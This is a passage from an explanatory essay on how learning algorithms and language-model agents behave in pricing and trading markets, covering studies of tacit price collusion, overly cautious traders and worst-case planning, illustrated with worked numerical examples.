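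Other learning programs don't always enforce high prices either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a newer kind of program could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price change unprofitable. In a model from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are also harder to sustain when the sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut.

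How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, which normally pushes prices down to about cost. Language-model agents that saw a round-by-round record of recent prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when competing with each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, moved toward competitive prices. A planner can't predict how a rival will behave from the name of its model, or from records of the same model in another firm's system.

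Learning speed also matters. Standard programs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price, and until then the language models earned more than those programs. The language models lost most of that advantage against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. So a planner in this kind of market can make up much of the difference by calculating what the prices it did not charge would have earned, provided it knows how customers respond to price.

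### Traders that learn too much caution

Learning programs can earn unusually high profits even when nobody punishes anyone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth, other people's orders arrive at random, and a market maker sets the price. An informed trader can earn more by placing larger orders, but these move the price and so reduce everyone's profit per share. In Tran and Yu's simpler version, which has two informed traders, each would earn an eighth more than under competition if both cut their orders by a quarter.

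Dou and colleagues' programs also used Q-learning, and in all conditions they earned more than competing traders should. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the asset's value, the programs learned to punish by trading aggressively for a period after a large price change. When random trading was heavy, they did not learn to do this and instead traded too cautiously.

For example, suppose a large order earns 10 or loses 6 with equal odds, for an average gain of 2, and a small order always earns 1. A program tries each once, then always chooses whichever has the better average so far. Half of all such programs lose 6 on their first large order and never place another, so their low estimate is never corrected. The others keep placing large orders, which can correct an estimate that is too high. At least half therefore end up placing small orders, which earn less on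 average. Dou and colleagues compare this effect to risk aversion.

The random orders in this market are due to chance, so a planner is right to treat them that way. But it misjudges the odds because it has stopped collecting the data that would correct its estimate. Tran and Yu found the same problem in their own simulation. Q-learning traders reduced their orders by 86% of the difference between the competitive level and the level that would maximize their joint profit. But a trader that placed larger orders profited, and its rival did not react. The excessive caution disappeared when the traders also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

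Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was none. The objection has some force for the cautious traders, who threaten nobody. For a planner, the name matters less than whether the other traders would respond to a change in its orders. A more practical doubt is that the simulated traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, and few real markets stay the same for that long.

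### Refusing to trade

A trader who can't predict the others could instead treat the odds as unknown and, like the cautious climber, judge each option by its worst case. The calculations below apply that rule to markets and do not come from the studies above.

Suppose a share will be worth either 120 or 80 in a year, and the trader knows only that the probability of 120 is between 0.4 and 0.7. The share's expected value is then between 96, the worst case for a buyer, and 108, the worst case for a short seller. A trader who follows the rule buys only below 96, sells short only above 108, and does nothing in between. A trader who settles on the midpoint probability, 0.55, values the share at 102, so he is willing to buy at any price below that and sell short at any price above it.

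At a price of 100, buying would gain 8 on average if the probability is 0.7 and lose 4 if it is 0.4. If all values in the range are equally likely, the cautious trader gives up an average gain of 2 by refusing to buy. This caution may also hurt other people, because a fund that has to sell will find no cautious buyers until the price drops below 96.

A cautious trader does better with the published predictors, but only if the range of returns they consider is wide enough. If trading costs 0.3% a month and the trader allows for returns between 0.26% and 0.58%, the worst case is a loss of 0.04%, so the trader stays out and avoids the losses that followed publication. The trader also misses a gain of about 0.1% a month in the years before publication, when the average return was 0.40%. But the trader has to think of including 0.26%. A longer record of the original pattern would narrow the range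 around 0.58% without showing what other investors will do when they read about it.

The fund with a debt to repay can't refuse to trade, but it can still use the worst case to decide how to sell. Suppose it knows that rivals will sell at most 5 units before it does, so the market will bring in between 1,700 and 1,800. The fund goes bankrupt if it raises less than 1,750, so it accepts the private offer of 1,760, even though it would make 40 more in the market if there were no rival. If it cared only about its average revenue, the private offer would be better only if the chance of facing a rival with 5 units to sell first exceeded 40%.

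For a seller with one competitor, worst-case planning can help keep prices high even when nobody enforces them. In Tran and Yu's two markets, a 10% price cut gained 0.39 against a rival that didn't match it and lost 0.18 against one that did. A seller who doesn't know which rival it faces and considers only the worst case won't make that cut. Yet if both rivals are equally likely, the cut gains about 0.1 on average, and it is worth making unless the chance of a match exceeds about 68%. Even a seller who plans for the worst could test the rival with a smaller cut, because in reruns of the experiment, cuts of up to 5% gained even against rivals that matched them.
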